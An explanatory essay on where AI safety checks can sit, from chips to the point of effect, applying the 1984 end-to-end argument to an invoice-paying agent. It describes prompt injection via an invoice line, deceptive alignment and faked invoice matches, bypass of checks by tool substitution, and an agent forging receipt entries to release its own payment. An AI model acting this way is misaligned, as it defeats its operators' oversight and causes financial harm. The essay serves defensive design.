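# Where in the computing stack an AI safety check can work

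## The layers of an AI system and what a check on them must do

An AI safety check is a mechanism that observes some of the events in an AI system, decides whether to allow them, and can block, change or report them. Engineers can place a check at many layers, which together form a stack: in the chips that do the arithmetic, in the software that runs the model, in a filter on the model's text, or at the bank, laboratory or machine that carries out the model's instructions. The choice of layer limits the rules that a check can enforce. For example, a check in a chip can block unapproved software from starting, but it can't distinguish an honest payment from a fraudulent one.

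Computer scientists have argued for decades about where in a system to place a function. The end-to-end argument, which Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark published in 1984, is that some functions can be complete only at the ends of a system. AI agents have made the question of placement more important. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and calling software tools to carry them out, so its output can move money or start a machine without a human reading it first. Such changes in the world outside the computer running the AI are called effects. In October 2026 Visa and the billing companies BILL and Billtrust announced a pilot in which agents start and complete business invoice payments without human authentication, according to Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026). The agents pay invoices that already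 have approval, as Bramwell (2026) notes in *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*.

### The layers, from the chip upwards

AI models run mostly on graphics processors, which are chips that multiply large tables of numbers quickly. Firmware is a small program stored on the device. It starts the hardware, sets clock speeds and power, and can check that the next piece of software has an approved signature before loading it.

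An operating system, such as Linux or Windows, shares the machine among programs. Programs use abstractions such as files and sockets (a socket is one end of a network connection) instead of controlling the disk or network card directly, and they request each operation through a system call. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) takes this arrangement as a model for agents. Agents also need system calls to access files, communicate and control processes, so *ClawLess* (2026), a proposed security system, intercepts those calls.

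An operator can run the agent's program in a sandbox, which confines it to a few files and processes, and behind a network gateway, which allows or blocks its connections to other computers. The agent framework, or harness, repeatedly sends text to the model, reads the reply and runs any tool the reply calls. A tool call is a short structured message containing the tool's name and arguments. The runtime is all the software that runs an agent and carries its actions, from the operating system to the tool interface. Vendors divide these layers differently. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, a post from August 2026, separates the harness from a "secure runtime", which holds identity, policy, credentials and audit records.

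The model is a very large set of numbers, fixed in training, that turns input text into output text a fragment at a time. An output filter, often a second model, checks the output text and can withhold it. The last layer is the point of effect, such as a bank's ledger, a DNA synthesiser or a motor controller, where a requested action changes something in the world. Someone other than the company running the agent often owns this layer.

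Real installations commonly split these layers across machines, with the model in a data centre and the framework on a company's own server. Each machine has its own chip, firmware and operating system, so a check in the lower layers of one machine covers only that machine's share of the work.

### One payment at every layer

An AI agent that pays a company's supplier invoices must not pay for goods the company never received. Accounts departments usually apply this rule by three-way matching, in which somebody compares the invoice with the purchase order and the goods receipt, the record of what arrived. The US government's purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), contain a version of this check in *32.905 Payment documentation and process* (2026). Payment depends on a proper invoice and satisfactory performance, and with few exceptions it also requires a receiving report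 or similar authorisation, with the quantities received and accepted and an official's signature. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes invoice matching among its office and business tasks for AI agents.

Suppose that a supplier bills the company $20,000 for 100 pumps and the agent pays.

| Layer | What the payment looks like there |
|---|---|
| Chip | Multiplications and additions, of the same kind as for a poem |
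| Firmware | Power draw, temperature, the version of the software that started |
| Operating system | System calls: a process opens a socket and writes some bytes, usually in encrypted form |
| Sandbox and network gateway | A connection from the agent's process to the payment service's address |
| Agent framework | A tool call with the supplier, invoice number, bank account and amount |
| Model | The text of the invoice, order and receipt going in; reasoning and a tool call coming out |
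| Output filter | A sentence reporting that the invoice matches the receipt |
| Point of effect | A ledger entry: $20,000 less in one account, $20,000 more in another |

None of these rows includes the pumps themselves. The closest is the text of the goods receipt in the model's input, which a warehouse clerk or a scanner recorded earlier. The semantic gap is the difference between what a layer can observe and what those observations mean for the rule being checked. *AgentSight* (2025), which describes a monitoring tool, uses the term for the distance between an agent's intent, expressed in ordinary language, and the stream of system operations that follows. For the invoice rule, the gap is widest at the chip, but it exists even at the bank.

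### Four kinds of property

A property is a condition that separates acceptable histories of the system and the world from unacceptable ones. Some properties concern machine events, for example "no process except the payment tool opens the file that holds the bank password" or "this chip starts only signed firmware". Everything these properties mention happens inside the computer, where some layer can in principle observe it.

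Other properties concern the requests that leave the agent, such as "no payment above $50,000, and none to an account missing from the supplier list". Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, call a property boundary-enforceable when it can be stated entirely in terms of the actions, arguments and state visible where the agent's requests leave it. They write it as a predicate Π(s, a, e, s′), where s is the state before the action, a is the action the AI issues, e is the event that the surrounding software emits in response, and s′ is the state afterwards. Including the state lets a rule depend on history. For example, s can hold the running total needed for a daily spending limit. The formula does not refer to the meaning of the model's reasoning, so a proof about such a property can cover every action a model might emit.

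That formula does not cover properties of a text's content, such as "the agent's report to the finance director contains no false statement." Moon and Varshney explicitly exclude truthfulness and non-deception from their guarantee. A check on content has to interpret the words and often compare them with outside facts, such as whether the pumps arrived when a report says they did.

The invoice rule belongs to a further kind, the properties about effects. The software engineer Michael Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gave the clearest account of why these are harder. A customer's requirement, for Jackson, is a condition on the environment, the part of the world with which a machine interacts. The machine touches that environment only through shared phenomena, events and states that belong to both, such as the switching-on of a lift motor. To show that a machine will satisfy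 a requirement R, an engineer needs a specification S of its behaviour at the shared boundary and a set of true assertions E about the environment, such that R follows from the two together:

E, S ⊢ R

In the invoice case, R is "the company never pays for goods it did not receive". A workable S is "the software releases a payment only if the receipts database holds a matching entry". S is a property of requests, and software can enforce it. But R follows only if E also holds, where E is "the database contains an entry only when the goods came". If a clerk signs for an empty pallet, the software satisfies S but the company still pays for goods it did not receive.

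Sometimes no specification can satisfy a requirement. Jackson imagines a lift customer who wants the system to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Conventional lift equipment cannot identify which passenger pressed the button or which one left, so no program can satisfy the requirement without different equipment. A company with no record of deliveries has the same problem, which better software for its agent would not solve.

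A log of an agent's requests can also be a poor guide to what the agent changed, because a request may or may not take effect after it is sent. Zhu and colleagues ran 15 open-weight models on 12 tasks that required a change to a simulated system, and made the first attempt at the change return an ambiguous reply. The change had gone through in half of these runs but not in the other half. The models completed 67 of the 180 runs where it had gone through and 14 of the 180 where it had not, compared with 70 of 180 under ordinary conditions. In 235 of the 310 runs where the ambiguous reply occurred, the agent neither successfully looked up the resulting state nor successfully retried.

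Benchmarks can score effects directly because their designers built the whole world the agent acts in. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests agents that run a business, measures fraud by the money that left the bank account. When a supplier ships too little, the benchmark counts what the agent paid. Outside a simulation, no single component has access to both the ledger and the actual contents of the warehouse.

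### Three demands on a check

A check at any layer needs access to the facts on which the property it checks depends. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) examines this requirement for payments by agents. It identifies five places where a payment can be observed: the agent's reasoning, the payment message, the settlement system, the seller, and the customer who authorized the agent. For each of twenty kinds of fraud and abuse, it records which of these places reveal it. One kind, in which the seller takes the full price but delivers a cheaper grade of service, is invisible from all five. The paper's detectors flagged it in 4% of cases, no more often than they flagged honest traffic.

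Documents can substitute for missing facts only to the extent that they are genuine. *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2019) reports that between 2013 and 2015 Evaldas Rimasauskas used a Latvian company with the same name as an Asian hardware manufacturer to collect over $120 million from two US internet companies. Banks received forged invoices and contracts supporting the transfers. The internet companies owed the money for real goods, so a check that the goods had been delivered would have passed every payment. The payments broke the rule that money should go to the supplier that is owed it.

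The component being checked must also be unable to bypass or alter the check. Preventing bypass requires complete mediation, which means that every action of the relevant kind passes through the check. According to NVIDIA, a control is ineffective if the agent can decline to invoke it. Alteration can be subtler than bypass. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* describes a malicious add-on that changes the list of folders where the system looks for programs, so that when the agent calls a trusted tool by name, a substitute runs instead.

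The data that the check reads must also be protected. If the agent that pays invoices can also write to the receipts database, it can add the entry that releases its own payment. Companies have long guarded against employees doing the same by assigning ordering, receiving and paying to different people. PYMNTS, in *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026), warns that an AI with access to email, purchasing, accounts and payments can undo those controls by combining the separate duties under one identity.

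Finally, a check must act before the harm is done. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), a system for governing groups of agents, intercepts an action after an agent proposes it and before the software that executes it commits the result. A later report may be enough where somebody can undo the effect, but the payments that Srivastava and Paul studied are irreversible once settled, and Rimasauskas quickly moved the stolen money to accounts in several other countries. Acting early also costs money. In Srivastava and Paul's data, one human review cost 143 times the median payment of $0.007, though that expense is small for a $20,000 invoice.

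A check may also have to run before the facts it needs exist. Srivastava and Paul's payments run over x402, a protocol in which the buyer pays before receiving anything, so there is no delivery to verify at the time of the decision. A company has the same problem if it pays suppliers in advance but not if it pays after delivery, so the contract terms matter more here than the software's design.

### Why the demands pull in opposite directions

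A check often has to sit higher in the stack to get the facts it needs, because each layer turns the operations of the one above into simpler ones and some of their meaning is lost. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a design for an agent operating system, compares two file writes, one that follows from sound reasoning and one that follows from a poisoned entry in the agent's memory. The two are identical at the system-call boundary, and the paper calls enforcement there "semantically blind". Sometimes, though, the necessary facts are lower down. If an attacker swaps the destination account after the agent has decided to pay, the agent's reasoning contains no trace of the swap, and Srivastava and Paul assign that fraud to a lower layer, the payment message.

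The need to withstand the agent, however, favours a check lower in the stack. A program reaches the disk and the network through the operating system, so a check on system calls applies whatever the program's code does. A check in the framework examines a tool's name and arguments, but the tool's code may then start another process or open a file not named in the arguments. Zou and colleagues conclude that enforcement based on meaning alone can be bypassed. NVIDIA adds that harnesses differ in how far users can change them. In DeepSeek Harness, for example, even core behaviours are plugins that users can replace, and a layer built to be modified cannot reliably protect its own controls.

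Lower layers of the stack can also be vulnerable, though. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system that let ordinary programs gain higher privileges and went undiscovered for nearly a decade.

*AgentKernel* tries to get both advantages by splitting the work. A component that interprets the agent's intent lists the permitted operations, and the kernel then restricts the tool and all its child processes to that list. This would stop a tool from exceeding its permissions if the agent has no other route to the outside, but it does not ensure that the list is correct. The design relies partly on a language model to recognise malicious input, and Zou and colleagues accept that such a classifier trades missed attacks against false alarms. If the classifier passes a forged goods receipt, the kernel will permit the payment.

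A bank avoids part of the difficulty because it is outside the agent's computer. The agent cannot rewrite the bank's software from within its own framework, and money in the account does not move without a ledger entry. But the bank has only the amount, the payee, the account's history and any documents the customer sends. The record of the pumps' arrival is in the company's warehouse system, which the bank does not normally check.

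## The end-to-end argument of 1984

Engineers who build a computer network have to decide which jobs the network should do and which it should leave to the programs that use it. Either side can detect errors, encrypt data, remove duplicate messages or confirm delivery, and sometimes both do. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, by Saltzer, Reed and Clark, three computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (M.I.T.), proposed a rule for these decisions. It argued that engineers can implement some functions "completely and correctly" only "with the knowledge and help of the application" at the end points of the communication system. The network can't provide such a function by itself, but the paper accepted that an incomplete version in the network can sometimes improve performance.

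### Careful file transfer

The paper's main example is a program that moves a file from computer A to computer B without damage. The transfer has five steps:

1. On A, the file transfer program asks the file system to read the file from the disk, and receives it in blocks of a fixed size.
2. The program passes the data to A's communication software, which splits it into packets, the small units that a network carries.
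3. The network moves the packets from A to B.
4. On B, the communication software takes the data out of the packets and hands it to B's half of the file transfer program.
5. B's half of the program asks the file system there to write the data to disk.

Saltzer, Reed and Clark listed five threats to the file. A's disk may return wrong data because of a hardware fault. The software on either computer may make a mistake while copying the data. The processor or memory may have a brief error during the copying. The network may drop, change or duplicate packets. Either computer may crash partway through.

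Saltzer and colleagues saw two problems with protecting the file by strengthening every step with extra copies, error detection and crash recovery. Protection against software mistakes requires correct programs, which are hard to write, and the author of the file transfer program doesn't write all the software involved. Doing everything three times would also be wasteful if each kind of failure is rare.

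"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" favors a single check at the end of a file transfer from computer A to computer B. The check uses a checksum, a short number calculated from a file's contents, and a damaged file almost always gives a different number. A stores a checksum with the original file. After B writes its copy to disk, it reads the copy back, recalculates the checksum and sends the result to A. If the two numbers match, A declares the transfer complete. Otherwise, A can start again. If failures are rare, the first attempt normally works. Two or more failures on the same file suggest that some part of the system needs repair.

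This comparison covers every threat on the list because it tests the copy on B's disk, whatever happened on the way there. After a crash, no matching checksum reaches A, so A does not treat the transfer as complete.

Suppose the operator now makes the network perfectly reliable. Packets no longer go missing or change in transit, but a disk fault, a copying mistake, a memory error or a crash can still ruin the file. The application therefore still needs all of its code, including the final checksum and the retry procedure. The better network makes retries less frequent, but it doesn't make the final result more correct.

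"Completely" should be taken to mean that an end-to-end check covers the whole path, not that it catches every error. *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"* (Moors, 2002) pointed out that no integrity check is certain, because damaged data can pass by chance. With a 32-bit checksum, that happens for about one random corruption in four billion.

### The M.I.T. gateway

A fault at M.I.T. showed what can happen without a final check. One of the university's network systems joined several local networks through gateways, computers that pass packets from one network to the next. The system used a checksum on each hop between gateways, because its designers assumed that data was most likely to be corrupted during transmission. Application programmers knew about the checksum and assumed the network was reliable, without realising that the data was unprotected while it was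 in a gateway's memory.

One gateway then developed an intermittent error that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes copied from its input buffer to its output buffer. The swap happened after the incoming hop's check and before the gateway computed the outgoing hop's checksum, so neither check detected the error.

At that rate, a file of 100,000 bytes has roughly a 10% chance of damage each time it passes through, and about a 63% chance over ten passes. Programmers repeatedly sent many of an operating system's source files through this gateway, and the swaps corrupted some of them. The owners had to compare their files with old listings by hand to find and correct the errors.

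The checksums detected the errors they were designed to detect, but the programmers wrongly assumed that if each link was reliable, the whole path was too. They might even have been better off with no checksums in the network, because they would have had an obvious reason to add their own.

Moors noted that checks on each hop have the advantage of helping to locate a fault. An end-to-end check can reveal that something is wrong, but it often can't identify the component responsible. At M.I.T., a final checksum would have exposed the damaged files but not shown that the gateway was at fault.

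### When low-level repair pays

Saltzer and colleagues did not conclude that networks should make no effort to be reliable. They considered a network that loses one message in every hundred. If each packet has a 1% chance of loss, independent of the others, all n packets of a file arrive with probability

0.99ⁿ

If a network loses 1% of packets independently, the chance that every packet arrives is about 37% for a file of 100 packets and 0.004% for a file of 1,000. An application that has to resend the whole file after any loss would need on average 2.7 attempts for the smaller file and about 23,000 for the larger one. If the network resends only the lost packets, the larger file takes on average about 1,010 packet transmissions in total.

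The network doesn't have to be perfect to give most of this benefit. If repair cuts the loss rate to one packet in a million, the 1,000-packet file arrives whole 99.9% of the time, and further improvement saves almost no retries. The application still needs its final checksum, because resending lost packets doesn't fix errors caused by a faulty disk. "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" therefore treats the network's reliability as an engineering trade-off about performance, not a requirement for correctness.

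Even for performance, the lower level isn't always the best place for a function. Many applications share a network, so a function built into it adds overhead even for those that don't need it. The network may also have less information than the application and do the job less efficiently. A file transfer program can repair errors early by having the receiver periodically send back a checksum of the part that has arrived, so that the sender retransmits only what was wrong. The end-to-end argument does not determine which layer should make these early repairs.

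### Receipts, duplicates and audits

The same reasoning applies to confirming delivery. The ARPANET, the research network that preceded the Internet, returned a short message to the sender whenever it delivered something to the destination computer. This helped to control congestion but was of little use to applications, which needed confirmation that the other computer had acted on the message. Only the target application can provide that confirmation, because its computer might crash between receiving a request and carrying it out.

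Duplicate requests are a similar case. A network can recognise and discard a packet it has accidentally delivered twice. But if an application gets no answer and sends its request again, the network carries two separate messages, and only the application can tell that they are the same request. The AI agents tested by Zhu and colleagues faced this problem when an ambiguous reply left unclear whether a change had gone through.

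Saltzer and colleagues also gave the example of a bank, whose audits catch both high-level mistakes, such as a withdrawal from the wrong account, and errors in how the underlying database coordinates its updates. The bank may therefore do better with a cheap database method that makes coordination errors very rare than with an expensive one that eliminates them.

This conclusion holds only if the bank can correct an error after the audit finds it. File transfer meets the same condition, since a failed attempt wastes time but leaves the original file intact.

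### Encryption for "something else"

Saltzer and colleagues gave three reasons for applications to encrypt their own data. If the network does it, the applications have to trust the network with the keys. The data is also exposed on the receiving computer after the network decrypts it and before it reaches the application. And the application still has to check that the message is authentic. An application that encrypts from end to end avoids the first two problems and checks authenticity with the same mechanism.

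In a less familiar passage, "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" adds that a system's designer may still want the network to encrypt all traffic automatically, to ensure that a misbehaving user or program does not deliberately transmit information that should stay secret. The designer can't leave this job to the application, because the application itself may be misbehaving. The network encrypts everything that enters it, so an outsider who taps the line can't read the data even if the program sent it unprotected.

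The mechanism can be as crude as one key for every computer on the network, provided the operator changes it often. But a shared key can't separate users who may see a particular file from users who may not, and it doesn't stop a program from sending secrets to another computer that holds the key. The 1984 paper calls the two kinds of encryption complementary, since neither can meet both requirements completely.

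In the file transfer, both halves of the program are designed to deliver the file intact, so the designer only has to ask which component has enough information to check it. A program that leaks data may have enough information to identify the data as secret, but it won't use that information to stop itself. The 1984 paper did not develop this case, although it is the closest of the paper's examples to an AI agent that its operator does not trust.

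### Finding the ends

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" also warned that the location of the ends depends on the application, using voice as an example. In a live conversation, a network that guarantees perfect delivery must request damaged packets again and hold back later ones until the replacements arrive. These delays disrupt the conversation more than a small gap in the sound would. It is better to play the damaged packet or a moment of silence, because the ends here are the two people, and a listener who misses a word can ask the speaker to repeat it.

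A recorded message reverses these priorities. A short delay on the way to storage does little harm, but accuracy matters more because the listener can't ask the sender to repeat a sentence. Correcting errors inside the network therefore becomes useful. The storage system is the receiving end, so it should order the packets and remove duplicates. Both cases use the same network and the same kind of data, so a designer can't decide where to correct errors from those alone.

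*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984) describes its argument as a guideline, not an absolute rule. Reed, who co-wrote the paper, made the point again in *Clarifying the End-to-End Principle* (2002), where he called it "a design principle, not an outcome" and said that people should use it together with knowledge of their own field.

In practice, designers often check for errors before data reaches its final destination. Most applications rely on TCP, the Internet's standard software for reliable delivery, to check for errors. TCP runs on the end computers, but Moors noted that it can't detect an error that occurs later, when the application writes the data to disk. Reading a file back from the disk would complete the check, but it doubles the disk access at the destination and brings little benefit for most applications, because errors inside a computer are rare. Moors concluded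 that the usual reliance on TCP is based on trust in the local machine and that the end-to-end argument does not justify it.

### Ends that do not trust each other

By 2001 the Internet had many users with conflicting aims. Blumenthal and Clark (2001), in *Rethinking the design of the Internet*, observed that the original examples assume "willing cooperation" between the end points. Spam, attacks on computers and Trojan horses (harmful programs disguised as useful ones) break that assumption. Governments, employers and copyright holders also wanted to intervene in communications between people who did trust each other.

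These demands changed the purpose of functions inside the network. Earlier proposals were usually meant to help an application, but many new ones were meant to block or restrict it. An application can't be expected to include a component that works against it, so Blumenthal and Clark concluded that such a component generally has to sit in the network. Their example was multiplayer games, where some players modify their own software to cheat. Designers can install cheat detection on every player's computer or route the traffic through a central server and check it there.

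A check at an untrustworthy end may still be good enough, depending partly on how many failures its owner can tolerate. Blumenthal and Clark considered a browser that records taxable purchases. Some users would find a version that leaves out the record, but a government might accept the lost revenue if the law made such versions risky to distribute or use. Wiretapping suspected terrorists is different, because nobody can compel them to use software that allows it, and a single missed conversation may be the important one.

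A control point inside the network must handle all the relevant traffic (complete mediation) and be able to read enough of it to make a decision. A company can often meet the first requirement by placing a firewall, a device that rejects suspicious traffic, on its few connections to the Internet. In the interior of the Internet, packets can take many routes, so no single point is certain to receive them all. Strong encryption defeats the second requirement by leaving little readable beyond the source and destination addresses. The device can then block or allow a whole communication, but it can't act on the contents.

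Blumenthal and Clark also described how this contest could escalate. If authorities tried to read private messages, users would encrypt them. A ban on unrecognisable messages might then lead users to hide secret messages inside ordinary ones. Even so, Blumenthal and Clark did not think this refuted the original argument. It concerned requirements that the end points can meet correctly, so it does not apply to a requirement that only the network can meet.

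Moors reached a related conclusion by considering congestion, which occurs when computers send more data than a network can carry. On the Internet, the sending computers do most of the congestion control, by slowing down when packets go missing. Moors thought it naive to expect commercial users to slow down for everyone else's benefit. Moors argued that the network should be responsible for controlling congestion, because congestion occurs in the network and the network can detect where. For any function, Moors proposed asking who is responsible for it and how far that party can trust the others to maintain it.

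### Placing functions where they can be trusted

Clark and Blumenthal (2011) made trust the main criterion in *The end-to-end argument and application design*. They returned to the file transfer, imagining a person in St. Louis who wants to move a file from a computer in San Francisco to one in Boston. She gets the file's checksum from the San Francisco computer, orders the transfer, gets the copy's checksum from the Boston computer and compares the two. This protects her against accidents. But if one of the computers deliberately corrupts the file and reports the checksum of the correct version, she may not detect the corruption.

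The 1984 check relies on an accurate report from the computer being checked, and more checksums from the same computer would not remove that reliance. Clark and Blumenthal argued that a careful procedure has to include some trustworthy components, and that if no part of a system is reliable, being careful becomes extremely difficult or impossible.

Clark and Blumenthal proposed to replace "end-to-end" with "trust-to-trust". In their version, a function can be complete and correct only if the part of the application that performs it runs somewhere it "can be trusted to do its job", which need not be the user's own computer. For example, a mail server can be a better place to filter spam and viruses, because it can compare messages sent to many people and stop a virus before it reaches a machine with a weakness that the owner can't fix. They considered users' inability to trust their own computers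 a more serious threat to the end-to-end argument than placing services in the network.

They also described a volunteer in Africa whose email server often crashed or lost messages. Email has no built-in confirmation that a message reached its reader, because its designers expected the servers to be very dependable. The volunteer and her correspondents had no practical way to change servers, so they numbered their messages in the subject line and acknowledged the numbers by return mail. This gave them an end-to-end check that relied on people they trusted instead of the server.

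But different parties may trust different components. Copyright holders wanted manufacturers to build "trusted systems" that would prevent users from copying music, and Clark and Blumenthal asked who was supposed to trust these systems. They preferred to let users decide what to trust, but recognised that employers and governments often decide for them. Two users who distrust each other can turn to a third party that both accept, such as a credit card company or the operator of a game server. Trust can also be limited to one task. By encrypting a message, a sender can rely on a router to forward it without trusting the router to keep the contents secret.

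This revision extends the argument to uncooperative ends but makes it harder to apply. Engineers can place a final checksum by listing what might go wrong between one disk and another. To decide whether a mail company or a government is trustworthy, they also have to consider its incentives, the law and the competition it faces, and two parties may reasonably disagree. A trusted party also still needs the knowledge that the original argument required. For example, a mail server that everyone trusts can't confirm that the recipient did what the message asked.

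## Applying the argument to AI: which component is the end

The end-to-end argument assumes that only the ends of a system have the information needed to perform a function completely (the knowledge premise) and that the ends are trying to perform it (the cooperation premise). The 1984 paper defended the knowledge premise at length but, as Blumenthal and Clark observed, assumed cooperation in its examples.

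In the file transfer, the program on computer B satisfies both premises, whereas an AI agent may satisfy only the knowledge premise. The agent often has more information about its next action than any other component, but its operator may have little assurance that it will use that information as intended.

### Mistakes, manipulation and other goals

The agent that pays supplier invoices must not pay for goods that never arrived. It may misunderstand this rule, for example by treating an order marked "approved" as proof of delivery. This is the mildest failure, because the agent will still run a better check if its operator supplies one and will accept the result.

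An outsider can also manipulate the agent. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, warns that AI systems can misbehave badly without any attacker, and that attackers can craft input to get the results they want. For example, a dishonest supplier could use prompt injection, adding a line to an invoice that instructs the agent to skip the comparison with the goods receipt. The agent cooperates until it opens that invoice, so a clean record on a thousand earlier invoices is little evidence of how it will handle the next one.

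The agent may also be pursuing something other than its assigned task from the start. If its training rewarded it for clearing invoices, it might record matches that it never made. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) discusses deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to follow its developer's intentions during evaluation but behaves harmfully once it has enough power. The paper treats this as an engineering problem and notes that some deception has already appeared in leading models. Relying on such an agent to check itself is like asking for a checksum from the computer that deliberately corrupted the file.

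### The case for the model

The model is the natural choice for the end if the criterion is information. Its input includes the invoice, the order and the user's instructions, and it produces the plan that the other layers receive only as separate requests. The two identical file writes in *AgentKernel*, one from sound reasoning and one from a poisoned memory, differ only in what happened inside the agent.

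Some rules also need more interpretation than a fixed list of forbidden requests allows. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI systems can now read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so it is outdated to imagine programmers translating a few laws into code, as legal scholars have tended to do. They expect future agents to be able to find the laws that apply, keep up with changes and consult lawyers in hard cases. They propose that the law require agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, to refuse illegal actions even when the people they work for want them.

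In this proposal, O'Keefe and colleagues treat cooperation as something to build. They want agents to have "a strong motivation to obey the law", and they accept that agents may not follow the law by default. The case for the model therefore depends on whether developers can produce that motivation and whether others can confirm it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, call for this confirmation before a government gives agents any of its power, including evidence that they will obey the law even when told not to.

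### The case for a check just outside the agent

An enforcement point outside the agent does not depend on the agent's motives. Engineers have used this arrangement with untrusted computers. Moors described military systems that use ordinary commercial computers for their performance, although nobody has proved that these computers will keep secrets. The designers put encryption on the communication links, so the computers need not be trustworthy.

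In August 2026 a group at the University of Chicago applied the same idea to AI agents. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, propose a gateway beside each agent that handles all its communication with the outside. This might seem to contradict the end-to-end argument, since it moves a function away from the endpoint and into the network. Tran and colleagues argue that it follows the 1984 principle, in five steps:

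1. A network policy is effective only with complete mediation of the traffic.
2. The end-to-end argument does not say that networks must always be simple. It places a function at the endpoints when only the endpoints can perform it correctly and completely.
3. For the control of outgoing data, the relevant endpoint is the agent.
4. An untrusted agent that others can manipulate cannot reliably block its own leaks, because the enforcer and the party under constraint are the same.
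5. A control outside the agent observes every outgoing flow and leaves no part of the job to be completed elsewhere.

The fourth step is persuasive, and it matches the 1984 paper's reason for encrypting all network traffic. But it shows only that the agent can't do the job alone. The network might be unable to do it either, so the conclusion depends on the fifth step, which requires the gateway to have enough information.

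### Independence without knowledge

The military computers are an easy case because the device on the link encrypts every message, so it needs no information about which ones are secret. An agent's gateway has to let some messages through in readable form and stop others, so it must be able to distinguish between them.

Tran and colleagues recognise this difficulty. They write that fixed rules can prevent an agent from contacting an unapproved service, but not from telling an approved one too much. For example, a user's medical details may be appropriate for a health application but not for a restaurant-booking service, even if the agent has permission to use both. Their design therefore adds a component that considers the user's intent, the current task and the agent's recent actions. They present it as a reference design and report no measurements of how well it would separate proper disclosures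 from improper ones.

Some of that added information comes from the agent. Tran and colleagues accept that an attacker could get a forbidden disclosure approved by manipulating the context the agent supplies. In that case the gateway makes its own decision but still relies on the agent's account of the facts. If the agent reports that the restaurant needs a diagnosis to prepare a safe meal, the gateway needs another source to check the claim.

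They also concede that the gateway can't observe what an external service does with data after it leaves the company. An approved booking service might pass the medical details to an advertiser. If the aim is to protect the user's privacy, then part of the job still has to be done elsewhere, which conflicts with the fifth step. The step is sound for a narrower function, such as blocking all traffic to destinations not on a list.

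An outside check can get some of the information it needs independently of the agent. A gateway for the invoice agent could read the goods receipt directly from a protected warehouse database instead of relying on the agent's summary. The designer has to arrange such a source for each property being checked, and sometimes none exists.

An outside observer may even have information that the agent lacks. In *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company hosting a model can review an account's whole history, perhaps hundreds of requests, while the model has to judge each request as it comes. Investigators can also use a completed attack as evidence of what the earlier requests were for. They consider this much easier than building safety into the model. But it often identifies misuse only after the harm has occurred.

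### The case for the point of effect

The institution or person at the point of effect may have facts that both the model and the gateway lack. Narayanan and Kapoor make this case with phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might mention a real project and an urgent deadline, without any malicious wording. Because the harm is in the web page or attachment, which the criminal never has to show to the model, the model could refuse to write such emails only by refusing to write emails in general.

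The recipient's email system can scan the attachment and check the link against a list of known harmful sites, and a browser can block the page. These defences work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the message, and the people who run them usually want to stop the attack. So the point of effect can satisfy both premises in this case.

Clark and Blumenthal give a more general reason to look beyond the computer. They distinguish the machines that send and receive data from the people who wanted something done, whom they call the "prime movers" and the ultimate endpoints. On this view, an AI agent is always an intermediary. When an agent pays an invoice, the endpoint is the company that owes the money, and the company may delegate the work only as far as it trusts the agent.

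But the same action can have different people at its ends. Clark and Blumenthal write that "one actor's end is another actor's middle". A phishing email has a criminal at one end and a victim at the other, and they want opposite things. The victim wants protection but may not know enough to recognise the fraud. The bank that pays for the missing pumps has the same problem. Being close to the harm gives an institution a reason or an opportunity to act, but not necessarily the relevant facts.

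### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded from the phishing example that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask or answer a safety question about a model alone, because safety depends on where and how people use it. They therefore argued that defences against misuse should be mainly outside the model. They made the same argument about disinformation. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true news stories, and a propagandist could add a misleading context afterwards. They cited social media research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

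In May 2024, the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, agreeing with many of their points but rejecting the general rule. O'Keefe argued that some safety measures make sense in the model, while others belong in the surrounding system or in the setting where people use it. A blanket statement against either kind does not help a designer choose between them.

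The 2024 positions are closer than their titles suggest. *AI safety is not a model property* is mainly about misuse, and it applies its argument less strongly to accidents and other failures. It also accepts that models should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, so the output alone is enough to make the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed nonconsensual intimate images as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject consented. A developer can still make the model refuse all nude images, though this also blocks some legitimate ones.

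In the best example for O'Keefe's side, which comes from the later work on law-following agents, a government orders its AI agents to do something illegal. The same government may run the gateway outside the agents, and the officials at the point of effect may want the order carried out. Legal immunity, O'Keefe and colleagues note, often protects officials and the state from accountability afterwards. A human employee might refuse the order, but O'Keefe and colleagues fear that agents without legal constraints would be much more willing to obey. The agent may then be the only component that has the necessary knowledge and could also be built to refuse. This safeguard fails if the government can replace the agent with a more obedient one, which is partly why they want a legal duty and not just a choice by developers.

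Phishing and the unlawful order differ in who has the facts and who wants to prevent the harm. In phishing, the criminal can hide the harmful page from the model, but the recipient's defences can examine it. An official giving an unlawful order may have to describe the illegal act to the agent, and the outside checks may belong to the wrongdoer. Neither example supports enforcing every safety property in the same place.

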